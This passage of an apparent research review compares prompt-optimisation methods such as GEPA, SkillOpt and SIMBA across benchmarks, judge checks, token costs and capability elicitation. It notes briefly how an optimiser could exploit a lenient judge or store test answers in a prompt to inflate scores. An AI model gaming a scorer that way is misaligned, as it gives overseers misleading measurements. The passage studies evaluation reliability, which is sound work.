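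*MoMHa* (2026), a method for optimising the program around a language model, includes a similar comparison on a text-classification task. The best accuracy was 57.0 percent when the optimiser was given full traces and 41.0 percent when it was given only scores. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered it to 34.9 percent, perhaps because the summaries left out which call had caused the failure. These figures are the highest from each search, so they include some luck, but they suggest that written feedback helps only if it locates the error.

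The answer may also depend on the task. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers in the feedback did no significant harm. They also tried leaving the correct answers out, which lowered accuracy on Web of Lies but made no significant difference on science questions or arithmetic. A model can improve its general approach to a science question without knowing which attempts failed, but it would find it much harder to guess that a scorer checks every citation against the cited page.

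### Checking the judges

The target model, the reflection model and the judges all came from OpenAI, so GEPA might have learned to exploit tendencies the judges share with the target. To check the judges, one researcher labelled 48 claim-source pairs without seeing the judges' decisions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the same pairs. The comparison covers 45 pairs.

| Comparison with the human labels | Relevance: agreement | Relevance: κ | Support: agreement | Support: κ |
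|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judges | 77.8% | 0.23 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.61 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The OpenAI relevance judge agreed with the human on 77.8 percent of pairs, but κ is only 0.23 because two graders who pass most pairs would agree on about 71 percent by chance. The judge was too strict in all ten of its errors. It marked pages as irrelevant because they did not support the specific fact, but support is a separate part of the reward.

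In seven of its nine disagreements with the human, the support judge was too lenient, mostly towards pages that were close to the topic. This is the more worrying kind of error, because an optimiser could exploit a lenient judge by teaching the agent to cite pages that look relevant but don't support its claims. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had compared eight judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions. On support, they found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy, but some judges were stricter than others. GPT-5.4-mini, the model that Lumer and colleagues used for support, was one of three that passed more claims than the human-reviewed labels did.

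Regrading the reports with another judge directly tests whether the gain depends on OpenAI's judges. On 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.069 with the OpenAI judges. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the gain under either judge, but the result gives no sign of such dependence. The score for working links also improved by 0.086, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the total gain. A program checks the links, so no judge's taste can have affected that part.

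### More tokens per question

The optimised agent used about 193,000 tokens per question, 32 percent more than the 146,000 used with the seed prompt. Almost all of the increase was in input tokens. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to the agent retrieving more text to support its claims. The longer system prompt must also contribute, since the agent resends it with every call, and nearly half of it is the answer key. The measurement covers only six questions per prompt.

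Part of the gain might therefore come from extra reading, which a developer could also get by raising the seed agent's search limit. The study doesn't compare the agents at equal token use, which would settle this. Onweller and colleagues' results make this explanation less likely, since GPT-5.4's claims became less well supported when it searched more. The prompt optimisation used about 40 million tokens, as many as the agent uses to answer about 200 questions with the new prompt.

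### Could a person have written the prompt?

Lumer and colleagues also tested a shorter prompt, which they call a hand-written recipe. They took the winning prompt and removed the two answer-key sections and two citation examples that contained answers. This left the rules about opening with the answer, matching claims to citations, checking pages, and choosing and numbering sources. They compared three prompts on 100 tasks about new topics.

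| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe minus seed prompt | +0.047 | −0.011 to 0.106 |
| Winning prompt minus recipe | +0.036 | −0.021 to 0.096 |
| Winning prompt minus seed prompt | +0.083 | 0.019 to 0.148 |

The recipe recovered 57 percent of the gain. Lumer and colleagues take this to mean that a developer who wrote down the rules would get most of the benefit without a search. But the intervals for the recipe's gain and the remaining gain both include zero, so the data are consistent with the recipe accounting for all of the improvement or none of it.

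The answers in the key should be useless on unseen topics, so removing them should not hurt performance. If the loss of 0.036 is real, deleting the two examples is a likely cause, because they also showed the agent what a good citation looks like. In that case, 57 percent is an underestimate of the value of the advice about citations.

The larger problem is that Lumer and colleagues took the recipe from a prompt that GEPA had already produced. The rules look obvious once written down, but the experiment tests whether they work without the memorised answers, not whether people could have found them unaided. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give someone the seed prompt, the training tasks and the scorer's feedback, but not GEPA's result.

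*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) provides a human baseline for a similar agent. Experts at Zeta Alpha, a search company in Amsterdam, had refined the agent's prompts for more than a year. GPT-4.1 Mini was the target model, the reflection model and the judge. The test had 50 computer-science questions.

| Starting prompts | No optimiser | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with a reflection instruction written for this task |
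|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line each | 0.513 | 0.654 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Written by experts | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

The experts' prompts scored 0.154 above the one-line prompts, 80 to 90 percent of GEPA's gain from the same starting point. GEPA scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the experts' prompts, and Câmara and colleagues warn that some differences may not be robust on a test this small. The comparison also slightly favours GEPA, because it could learn what the scorer rewards, including verbatim excerpts from sources, while the experts had written their prompts for a working product.

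GEPA barely improved the experts' prompts with its standard reflection instruction. It improved them by 0.034 with the instruction written for this task, but that instruction also contains human knowledge. People who know a research agent well can evidently write most of what GEPA finds, although these experts took more than a year and each optimiser had a budget of $50 per round.

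## Independent replications and comparisons

Other groups have since run GEPA on tasks and models that the original paper did not cover. They often found gains too, but most were smaller than the 12-point average that Agrawal and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1 Mini, and some searches found nothing better than the seed prompt. Differences in seed prompt, task and target model each explain part of the variation between studies. Some of the gains came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

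### GEPA and SkillOpt on two locally run models

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compares the two optimisers on open-weight models that reason before they answer, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, and the researchers used a version compressed mostly to about 2 bits per parameter so that it would run on a laptop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the reflection model for both target models.

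The researchers tested each target model on the same held-out tasks under four conditions: a one-line seed prompt, GEPA's prompt, the seed plus SkillOpt's skill document, and a prompt that a person wrote with ordinary care. The tasks were 500 from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The HotpotQA score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the MATH-500 score is the share of answers that match exactly.

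| Benchmark and target model | One-line seed | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

GEPA gained 5.6 and 7.6 points on MATH-500, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for the study's eight main comparisons. GEPA's prompt also scored 3.6 points higher than the hand-written one with each model. Neither optimiser helped on HotpotQA. With Qwen, GEPA used 1,220 rollouts and then returned the seed prompt unchanged, so the 500 answers were identical to the seed's. With DeepSeek, it found a new prompt, but the small validation gain was within the range expected from chance (see the section on selection noise).

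This clearly conflicts with the original experiments, in which GEPA raised HotpotQA scores by 20 points on Qwen3 8B and 31 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The main reason is probably that the two studies use the same name for different tasks. Agrawal and colleagues' agent had to search Wikipedia twice, and its seed prompt did not explain the second search. In the later study, the model only has to answer the question from ten supplied paragraphs, two of which contain what it needs, and one line is enough to explain that task.

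A pilot that started both optimisers from a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt supports this reading. GEPA used 1,290 rollouts and almost ten hours, then returned the prompt it had started with, while SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits. The researchers switched to one-line seeds for the main study to leave more room for improvement, but GEPA still found none. The hand-tuned prompt scored about 2 points below the one-line seed with both models, so a short seed does not guarantee room for improvement. GEPA's large gains on HotpotQA seem to have depended on a seed that left out something the model needed to know.

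### Reasoning, answer format and completed requests

The study separates three layers at which a prompt can raise a score. At the reasoning layer, the model works out an answer it previously got wrong. At the answer-format layer, it gives a complete final answer in a form the scorer accepts. At the completion layer, the request finishes before the time limit.

To find out which layer DeepSeek's MATH-500 gain belonged to, the researchers inspected every problem whose result changed.

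| Result with the seed | Result with GEPA's prompt | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 209 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 |
| No final answer, out of tokens | Right | 12 |
| Right value in a form the scorer rejected | Right | 6 |
| Right | Missing or truncated answer | 3 |
| Right | Wrong value | 1 |

All 18 improvements were in answer formatting. The researchers found no case where GEPA's prompt corrected demonstrably wrong reasoning. The prompt tells the model to output only the boxed answer, to write exact values such as 12π rather than 37.7, and to write multiple-choice letters in the same form as the answer key. It includes only a few mathematical reminders. Average output length fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens.

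The six rejected answers are not evidence about the model's ability, since a more tolerant scorer would have accepted them under the seed prompt. The 12 unfinished answers are harder to classify. DeepSeek used all 4,096 tokens on each of these problems and returned an empty response, so nobody can check whether it was close to a solution or making no progress. With GEPA's prompt, it solved them within the same limit. The agent's output therefore improved, and the score under the seed prompt had understated what the model could do with 4,096 tokens.

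The reason for Qwen's gain is less clear. GEPA's prompt solved 22 problems that the seed prompt missed and lost 3 that it had solved. Each condition had one timeout, so the difference doesn't come from how many requests completed. However, a request counts as complete whenever the server returns a response, even an empty one, as DeepSeek's did 12 times. Qwen's new prompt also demands a boxed answer and warns against exhaustive searches and loops. Fifteen of the net 19 extra solutions were in intermediate algebra, which could reflect better algebra or fewer long calculations that never reached an answer. The researchers claim only that the outcomes improved, not the reasoning.

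Failed requests matter most in an earlier run with Qwen, when the server was unreliable. GEPA raised the MATH-500 score from 80.4 to 85.2, a gain of 12 problems. But 40 requests failed under the seed prompt and 26 under GEPA's, so the 14 fewer failures could account for the whole gain. SkillOpt scored highest, at 86.4. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the smoother second run as their main result after they had both sets of scores.

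In the main run, GEPA's prompt cut Qwen's average time per problem from 143 to 99 seconds but raised total token use by 63 percent, because the input grew from about 163 to 1,414 tokens.

### SkillOpt's gain that reversed

SkillOpt accepted one of its 20 proposed edits for Qwen on HotpotQA. The validation score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but on the held-out test the agent scored 3.2 points lower than with the plain seed. With DeepSeek, the one accepted edit raised the validation score by 0.8 points, but the finished document lost 6.2 points on the test.

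The DeepSeek edit told the model to include attached qualifiers and full phrases. If the correct answer is "8,211" and the model writes "8,211 at the 2010 census", every word of the correct answer is present, but only one of the four words that the scorer counts is right. F1 combines the two shares as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that are correct and R is the share of the correct words that the model gave. Here P is 0.25 and R is 1, so the score is 0.4 for an answer most people would accept. Part of the 6.2-point loss is therefore wordiness rather than lost ability.

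A validation gain of 0.8 points could easily be luck, but a gain of 15.6 points probably isn't. SkillOpt started with a one-line skill document attached to the prompt, while the test baseline had no such document. With the starting document, Qwen scored 62.0 on the validation tasks, 20 points below the plain seed's test score. With the finished document, it scored 77.6 on validation and a similar 78.9 on the test. The edit may therefore have been a real improvement that recovered most of the points lost by attaching a skill document at all. None of the four test conditions used the starting document, so the comparison can't confirm this. The researchers note that their SkillOpt result does not isolate the effect of the accepted edits.

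On MATH-500, SkillOpt gained 6 points on the validation set with both DeepSeek and Qwen, but on the test set it gained only 0.4 points with DeepSeek and 3.6 with Qwen. The DeepSeek skill document mixed general advice with fragments of training problems, such as a note on right triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17. These results fall well short of those in the SkillOpt paper, which reported that the method was best or tied for best across 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent program.

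### Chess puzzles and the ranking of models

One search per model and task can't show how much the outcome depends on chance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight target models, three times for each combination. One optimiser could not work with one of the models, which left 141 searches. The study cost about $800, partly because scoring a chess puzzle is almost free.

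For each chess puzzle, the model receives the position as text with a list of legal moves, and must find every move of the stored solution. Lesort and colleagues used 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. Every search started from the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The reflection model was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55 percent of the puzzles, far more than any of the target models.

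| Target model | Seed (%) | GEPA (%) | Best optimiser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 (SIMBA) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 (GEPA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 12.3 (GEPA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 (GEPA) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 (SIMBA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | None beat the seed |
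| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 (SIMBA) |

GEPA raised the average for six of the eight models and had the highest median gain of the six optimisers. These results match Agrawal and colleagues' findings on its reliability, but the gains were smaller than they reported, at 2 points at most.

SIMBA had the largest single effect. It has the target model attempt the same tasks several times, compares good attempts with bad ones, and adds either a rule or a successful attempt as a worked example to the prompt. SIMBA's prompts moved Flash Lite from third to first among the eight models. Its lead over Muse Spark is only about six puzzles, and Lesort and colleagues picked the best of the six optimisers by test score, so the order of these two models could easily change. The evidence that Flash Lite closed a gap of more than 5 points is stronger, because all four optimisers that add worked examples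 from successful attempts brought it above 32 percent.

Two of those four methods only add examples and leave the instructions unchanged, and they raised Flash Lite's score to 32.4 and 33.2. This supports Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, who argue for worked examples, over Agrawal and colleagues, who argue for instructions alone. But whether examples help seems to depend on the model, since the simpler of the two methods lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.5 points.

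An evaluator who had tried only GEPA on Flash Lite would have found a gain of 0.7 points and might have concluded that the model had almost no headroom, when it had at least 7.6 points. Three GEPA runs gave similar results, which would have made that conclusion seem more reliable, but repeating a method doesn't reveal gains that the method can't find.

Four combinations of optimiser and model returned the seed in every search: COPRO, which rewrites instructions using only scores, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Muse Spark, and SIMBA and a random search over examples, both with GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the four used GEPA. No optimiser raised Luna's average. Luna writes about 1,500 tokens before each move and Muse Spark about 8,200, so they may already do what a better prompt would ask for. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini answer in about 12 tokens and also gained little, so how long a model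 reasons doesn't by itself predict how much it gains.

Lesort and colleagues also tested each model with the best prompts found for the others. Of 49 such pairings, 31 scored higher than with the seed prompt, 16 scored lower and 2 scored the same. The prompt found for Jev 1.13, a classifier that picks from the legal moves rather than writing text, transferred best, improving all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6 percent, above the average that any optimiser reached working directly on that model. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others, so much of that gain was evidently specific to Flash Lite.

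The gains did not clearly extend to playing chess. Three models played games of up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, with their original and optimised prompts. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a difference within the variation between runs. It attempted 10 illegal moves with the optimised prompt, up from 5 with the original. With 30 games per prompt, the test could have missed a modest improvement.

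### Answers gained and lost

A higher average can also hide tasks that the agent used to get right. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted such changes with their own reflective optimiser, which uses GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. If R is the number of test tasks that become right and G the number that become wrong, then

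net change = R − G and churn = R + G

Some of their results follow. The task in Hearsay is to decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under United States law. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, here from six subjects.

| Benchmark and target model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7 | 71.1 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9 | 66.7 | 12 | 2 |
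| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3 | 50.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4 | 73.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o Mini | 71.4 | 69.4 | 8 | 9 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o Mini | 75.1 | 77.2 | 31 | 23 |

On Hearsay with GPT-4o Mini, 17 of 49 answers changed, while the score moved by one task. In five of the nine combinations tested, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change in score.

Some of the changes in results occur because the model's answers vary between attempts. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on IFBench, one of 42 results changed, while editing the prompt changed ten. On AIME, two runs of the same prompt with GPT-4o Mini solved four and three problems. These checks suggest that the edits cause most of the changes on IFBench, but they are too small to show whether this is true of the other benchmarks.

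The lost answers matter for measuring ability, because an evaluator who reports only the better prompt's score will miss problems that the model has solved. GPT-4.1 Mini solved 16 of the 30 AIME problems with the seed prompt and 15 with the optimised one, but it solved 19 with at least one of the two. A second attempt with the same prompt might also have added a problem or two. The lost answers matter less for Hearsay, where a guess is right half the time.

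In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. The test gain was 66 percent of the validation gain, though Mitra and Mahmud also give 61 percent. In three runs, the validation score rose but the test score fell by one task. From the second round, GPT-5 also reads the validation tasks whose results changed, so the validation scores could be more misleading than GEPA's. Even so, a larger share of the validation gain carried over to the test than with Lumer and colleagues' research agent, where about half did.

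Mitra and Mahmud measured how much such exposure can raise accuracy by deliberately giving an earlier version of their optimiser Hearsay's test tasks. Accuracy on 64 tasks rose from 68.8 to 95.3 percent, but reached only 73.4 percent when they withheld the test tasks. A prompt can evidently store enough information about a small test to make a mediocre classifier look excellent. The research agent's stored answers had no such effect, but that agent could look most of them up.

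Mitra and Mahmud's results agree with the original GEPA experiments on PUPA. Their optimiser raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 68.2 to 80.7 on the continuous score that Agrawal and colleagues use, and GEPA had raised it from 78.6 to 94.5. On AIME, GEPA gained 10 points with the same target model, while Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser lost 3. But they tested a different optimiser from GEPA, and a loss of one problem out of 30 is no evidence that prompts fail to help in mathematics.

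### Comparisons that reuse published scores

Acharya and colleagues compared SPLICE, an optimiser that lets developers freeze parts of a prompt, with GEPA and other optimisers on several benchmarks. They took the other optimisers' scores from earlier papers and followed their test procedures. The baseline is the unoptimised score from the same source.

| Benchmark and target model | Baseline | GEPA | Best other rival | SPLICE |
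|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, Gemma-3-27B | 44.6 | 42.0 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 | 91.9 | 89.9 | 92.6 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49.3 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.6 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 96.2 |

GEPA and SPLICE tie on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions. GEPA gained 3.1 points there, or about six questions, which is within the range of chance. SPLICE leads on AIME by the equivalent of one and a half problems. On PUPA, the version of GEPA that merges candidates scored 96.5, slightly above SPLICE.

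GEPA's worst result in any of these comparisons is on the sentiment benchmark SST-5, where it scored 2.6 points below the baseline while the other published methods scored between 53 and 56. Elsewhere in their paper, Acharya and colleagues report a series of runs with the same model in which SPLICE's seed prompt scored 56.2 on the SST-5 test before any optimisation, and the search raised this only to 56.3. If the main comparison used the same seed, about 14 of SPLICE's 17 points over GEPA came from a better starting prompt. With DeepSeek-V3.2, whose baseline was already 56.0, every method finished between 56.4 and 57.4.

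Seed quality doesn't explain why GEPA did worse than OPRO and EvoPrompt, whose published scores come from the same comparison. The labels may be part of the reason. SST-5 asks for one of five grades of sentiment, and the difference between "positive" and "very positive" is hard for a reflection model to turn into a rule. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* offers a similar hypothesis for its own results, that a wrong answer on MATH-500 often points to a definite fix, such as using exact values, while a low F1 on HotpotQA may only mean the answer was worded differently. OPRO uses only scores, so explanations of arbitrary labels would not mislead it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and GEPA's 42.0 is a single published figure that Acharya and colleagues did not rerun.

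The gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, is suspiciously large. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 65 percent on expert science questions, so it is hard to believe that it could solve only 26 percent of these tasks. The baseline prompt presumably led to answers that the scorer could not parse. If so, most of GEPA's 66-point gain came from fixing the answer format, and any prompt with a clear output rule would have achieved much of it.

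An experiment by Acharya and colleagues supports the reasoning behind GEPA's Pareto selection. They ran SPLICE on BIG-Bench Hard with a pool of four candidates and varied how many places they reserved for candidates with a different parent. With no reserved place, the score on the search tasks stayed near 21 percent for all 13 steps. With one or more, it passed 92 percent by the fourth step. They ran each version only once, and the same setting made little difference on other benchmarks, so variety among candidates seems to protect against an occasional bad search.

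### Do the edits follow the errors?

GEPA's authors attribute its success to a model diagnosing its own errors in words. Earlier methods such as TextGrad go further and treat the diagnosis as a gradient. If L is the evaluation of an answer, ŷ the answer and θ the prompt, the analogy borrows the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) · (∂L/∂ŷ)

Of the three calls that TextGrad makes to a language model, the first supplies ∂L/∂ŷ and the second turns it into ∂L/∂θ.

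Melcer and colleagues tested this analogy's predictions using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, the Web of Lies puzzles and multi-step arithmetic. If the steps matter, three calls should work better than a single request for a better prompt. They did only on Web of Lies, and on arithmetic there were signs that the single request worked better. The analogy also predicts that wrong answers in the training data will lower performance, but the earlier finding was that they caused no significant loss.

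Melcer and colleagues ran their optimiser for 100 steps, or ten passes through the 30 training questions, and accuracy on those questions was about the same as after the first pass. Numerical training on 30 examples would soon fit them closely. When they trained for 100 steps on consistently wrong answers, the model did not learn to give them. These results contrast with the near-perfect Hearsay score after exposure to the test. Melcer and colleagues' optimiser processed three questions at a time, while Mitra and Mahmud's received every success and failure in its working set at once, which makes it much easier to write a prompt that covers all of them.

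Asking Claude to improve the seed prompt without showing it any questions or answers raised accuracy on science and arithmetic, while asking it only to rephrase the prompt did not. Using the training questions brought further gains on arithmetic and Web of Lies. Much of the benefit on such tasks therefore comes from general advice that the reflection model could give without seeing the target model's errors.

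In a follow-up on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues examined why checking new prompts on a validation set can help. Generating one new prompt per step and keeping it only if it scored higher was no better than accepting every prompt unchecked. Generating five and keeping the best was significantly better. The benefit came mostly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and less from rejecting bad ones. That fits Zhou and Cheng's success with a large pool of prompts and few validation runs.

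None of these tests used GEPA, and most of the versions with validation had only five runs, too few to detect even a fairly large effect. There is also some evidence that diagnosis helps. On SST-5, Acharya and colleagues added written criticism to a method that generates several prompts and keeps the best. The criticism raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points at every number of prompts they tried, although the margins of error overlapped.

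More detailed feedback does not necessarily produce a better prompt. Mitra and Mahmud gave their optimiser an exact list of the answers that its previous edit had gained and lost, and compared it with a version that received only the current successes and failures. They ran each version five times on Hearsay with GPT-4o Mini. The list made edits less disruptive, reducing churn on the 25 training tasks from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both versions.

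## Whether the ability lies in the model or in the prompt

The feedback function and the reflection model can both add outside information to a prompt, so a gain on fresh tasks may not come from the target model's weights alone. Some experiments vary these inputs, and others test whether the finished prompt still helps a different model.

### Chip programs and technical manuals

In Agrawal and colleagues' test with the AMD chip, GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each program, or kernel. After each attempt it received the compiler errors and speed measurements, and the agent kept the best version. The score was the average use of the chip's vector units.

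| Set-up | Vector utilisation (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.25 |
| Agent that looks up manual passages | 16.33 |
| The same agent, optimised with MIPROv2 | 19.03 |
| Agent with one GEPA prompt, no look-up | 26.85 |
| Kernels from the whole GEPA search, no look-up | 30.52 |

The last figure presumably takes the best kernel for each task from any of the prompts that GEPA tried. The plain agent had ten attempts at each kernel, while the search had many more, so some of the rise from 4.25 to 30.52 percent comes from extra attempts. Agrawal and colleagues were using GEPA to solve a fixed list of problems, and they deliberately put the same tasks in the training and validation sets. That is reasonable for someone who needs fast kernels, but it leaves no held-out test. They also stored the model's outputs so that rerunning a prompt could not produce a better answer by chance, though each new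 prompt still could.

The 26.85 percent is more informative, because a single prompt produced it with ten attempts per kernel. The agent did not look anything up while it worked, but GEPA could write manual passages from the feedback into the prompt. Giving the agent those manuals without GEPA raised utilisation by 12.1 points, just over half of the 22.6-point gain from the GEPA prompt. The other 10.5 points could come from a better selection of passages, lessons from the compiler errors or tuning to these kernels.

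The test gives a lower bound on what GPT-4o can do with this prompt on these kernels, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o already knew how to program the chip. A programmer who has never used a chip will also write better code for it after reading the manual, which shows that she can use a manual rather than that she already knew the chip. Trying the prompt on new kernels and repeating the search without manual passages in the feedback would give better evidence. Whether the knowledge came from the model or the manual matters less to a safety evaluator if the manual is public, since an attacker could paste in the same passages.

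In a second test, GPT-4o wrote code for an older NVIDIA graphics chip. Its code ran faster than the standard version on almost none of the 35 tasks at first, but on over 20 percent of them as the search continued. This test has the same weakness, because the search again ran on the tasks it was meant to solve, and a larger budget also meant more attempts.

### Facts the target model lacks

*Beyond Elicitation* (Xu, Zhang and Liu, 2025) presents KPPO, an optimiser designed to add knowledge to the prompt. For each error, a reflection model generates an explanation, the missing fact and a suggested place for it in the prompt. The reflection model was DeepSeek-V3, and the targets were the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. The table shows average accuracy on 15 financial, legal and medical benchmarks, and accuracy on one of them, MedConceptsQA, which tests knowledge of what medical codes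 mean.

| Method | Llama: average | Llama: medical codes | Qwen: average | Qwen: medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1 | 28.3 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 30.0 | 58.4 | 35.0 |
| Plain prompt with web search | 61.9 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| KPPO | 67.6 | 51.7 | 64.9 | 53.3 |

OPRO, which searches for better-scoring instructions, barely helped. Its prompts contained about two statements of domain knowledge on average, against about 57 in KPPO's. One of KPPO's statements was that a certain procedure code ending in "0Z" means no device was used. An instruction to think carefully would not give a model this fact if it had never learned the code. Web search helped Qwen exactly as much as KPPO did on this benchmark, as we would expect if the facts themselves were responsible for the improvement.

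The size of the effect is uncertain. The medical-code scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the test probably had 60 questions and Llama improved from 17 correct answers to 31. Xu and colleagues also chose training questions that resembled the evaluation questions, which would make the added facts more useful than in ordinary use. Some of those facts were wrong. An audit by another language model and human checkers found 92.5 percent of them accurate.

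Xu and colleagues did not test GEPA, but its standing instruction also asks for specialised facts.

### When the reflection model is stronger

If a stronger model writes the prompt, some of the target model's gain may come from the stronger model's ability rather than its own. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, ran GEPA with 28 pairs of target and reflection models. GPT-5 wrote prompts for itself and for six Qwen3 models, and each Qwen3 model wrote prompts for itself and for the smaller ones.

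The target had to decide whether a clinical note contained a medical error. All the training and validation notes were adapted from exam questions. The researchers tested the prompts on 597 more of these and on 328 real hospital notes with errors added by hand.

| Target model | Exam-style notes: seed | Exam-style notes: GEPA | Hospital notes: seed | Hospital notes: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 57.6 | 72.9 |
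| Qwen3-32B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 61.5 | 53.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 gained 9.6 points on exam-style notes and 15.3 on hospital notes with prompts it wrote itself, so its improvement can't have come from a stronger reflection model. The feedback could have supplied knowledge, because it included each wrong sentence with its correction. GPT-5's best prompt contains medical facts, such as the usual cause of a certain heart infection. But GEPA used no hospital notes to optimise the prompts, and most models gained more on those notes than on the exam-style ones. This suggests facts from particular training notes were not the main cause of the gains.

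Myles and colleagues point to a change in how readily the models report an error. With the seed prompt, Qwen3-32B reported errors in 76.2 percent of the exam-style notes that had none. GEPA's prompts included instructions to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. False alarms fell substantially, but the models missed slightly more real errors.

Suppose that 50 of 100 notes contain an error. A model that flags 45 of the flawed notes and 38 of the correct ones classifies 57 notes correctly. If a new prompt makes it more cautious, so that it flags 40 flawed notes and 20 correct ones, it classifies 70 correctly. The model may be no better at telling good notes from bad ones, because applying a stricter cut-off to the same judgements could produce the same change. In that case, the new prompt has revealed an ability that the old cut-off hid. Comparing the two prompts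 at the same false-alarm rate would show whether the judgements had also improved.

The pairings give only limited support to the idea that GPT-5 passed on its medical knowledge. On the exam-style test, gains were most consistent when GPT-5 wrote the prompt. On the validation notes, however, the best reflection model was usually GPT-5 or the target itself, and GPT-5's prompt for Qwen3-0.6B did much worse than the one Qwen3-0.6B wrote for itself. The two smallest models stayed close to 50 percent on both tests, evidently because they couldn't apply the advice in their prompts.

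Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reflection model more cleanly. They ran GEPA on hard mathematics problems with the same partly trained Qwen3 4B as the target and changed only the model that wrote the prompts. The target solved 16.2 percent of the validation problems on average with prompts from the original Qwen3 4B, and 24.4 percent with prompts from the much larger Kimi-K2. The best prompt from each model scored 26.7 and 31.7 percent, respectively. An evaluator who used Kimi-K2 would therefore have reported a higher score for the same target weights.

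Lu and colleagues then trained the small model with Kimi-K2's prompts, and it finished 6.3 points behind the version trained with its own prompts. They infer that Kimi-K2's prompts led to reasoning too far from what the small model could produce unaided, so it learned less from those attempts. This would fit the idea of borrowed ability, but the result reversed with another set of training problems and the same settings, when the model trained with Kimi-K2's prompts finished 2.8 points ahead.

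The self-written prompts provide better evidence of latent ability. On 1,980 problems that had been hard for the model earlier in training, they raised its average success rate from 47.7 to 53.0 percent. GEPA had seen the answers to fewer than 300 of them. Lu and colleagues also report that the prompts helped with 202 of the 559 problems on which six ordinary attempts had all failed. That figure is less convincing because six more ordinary attempts would have solved some of those problems.

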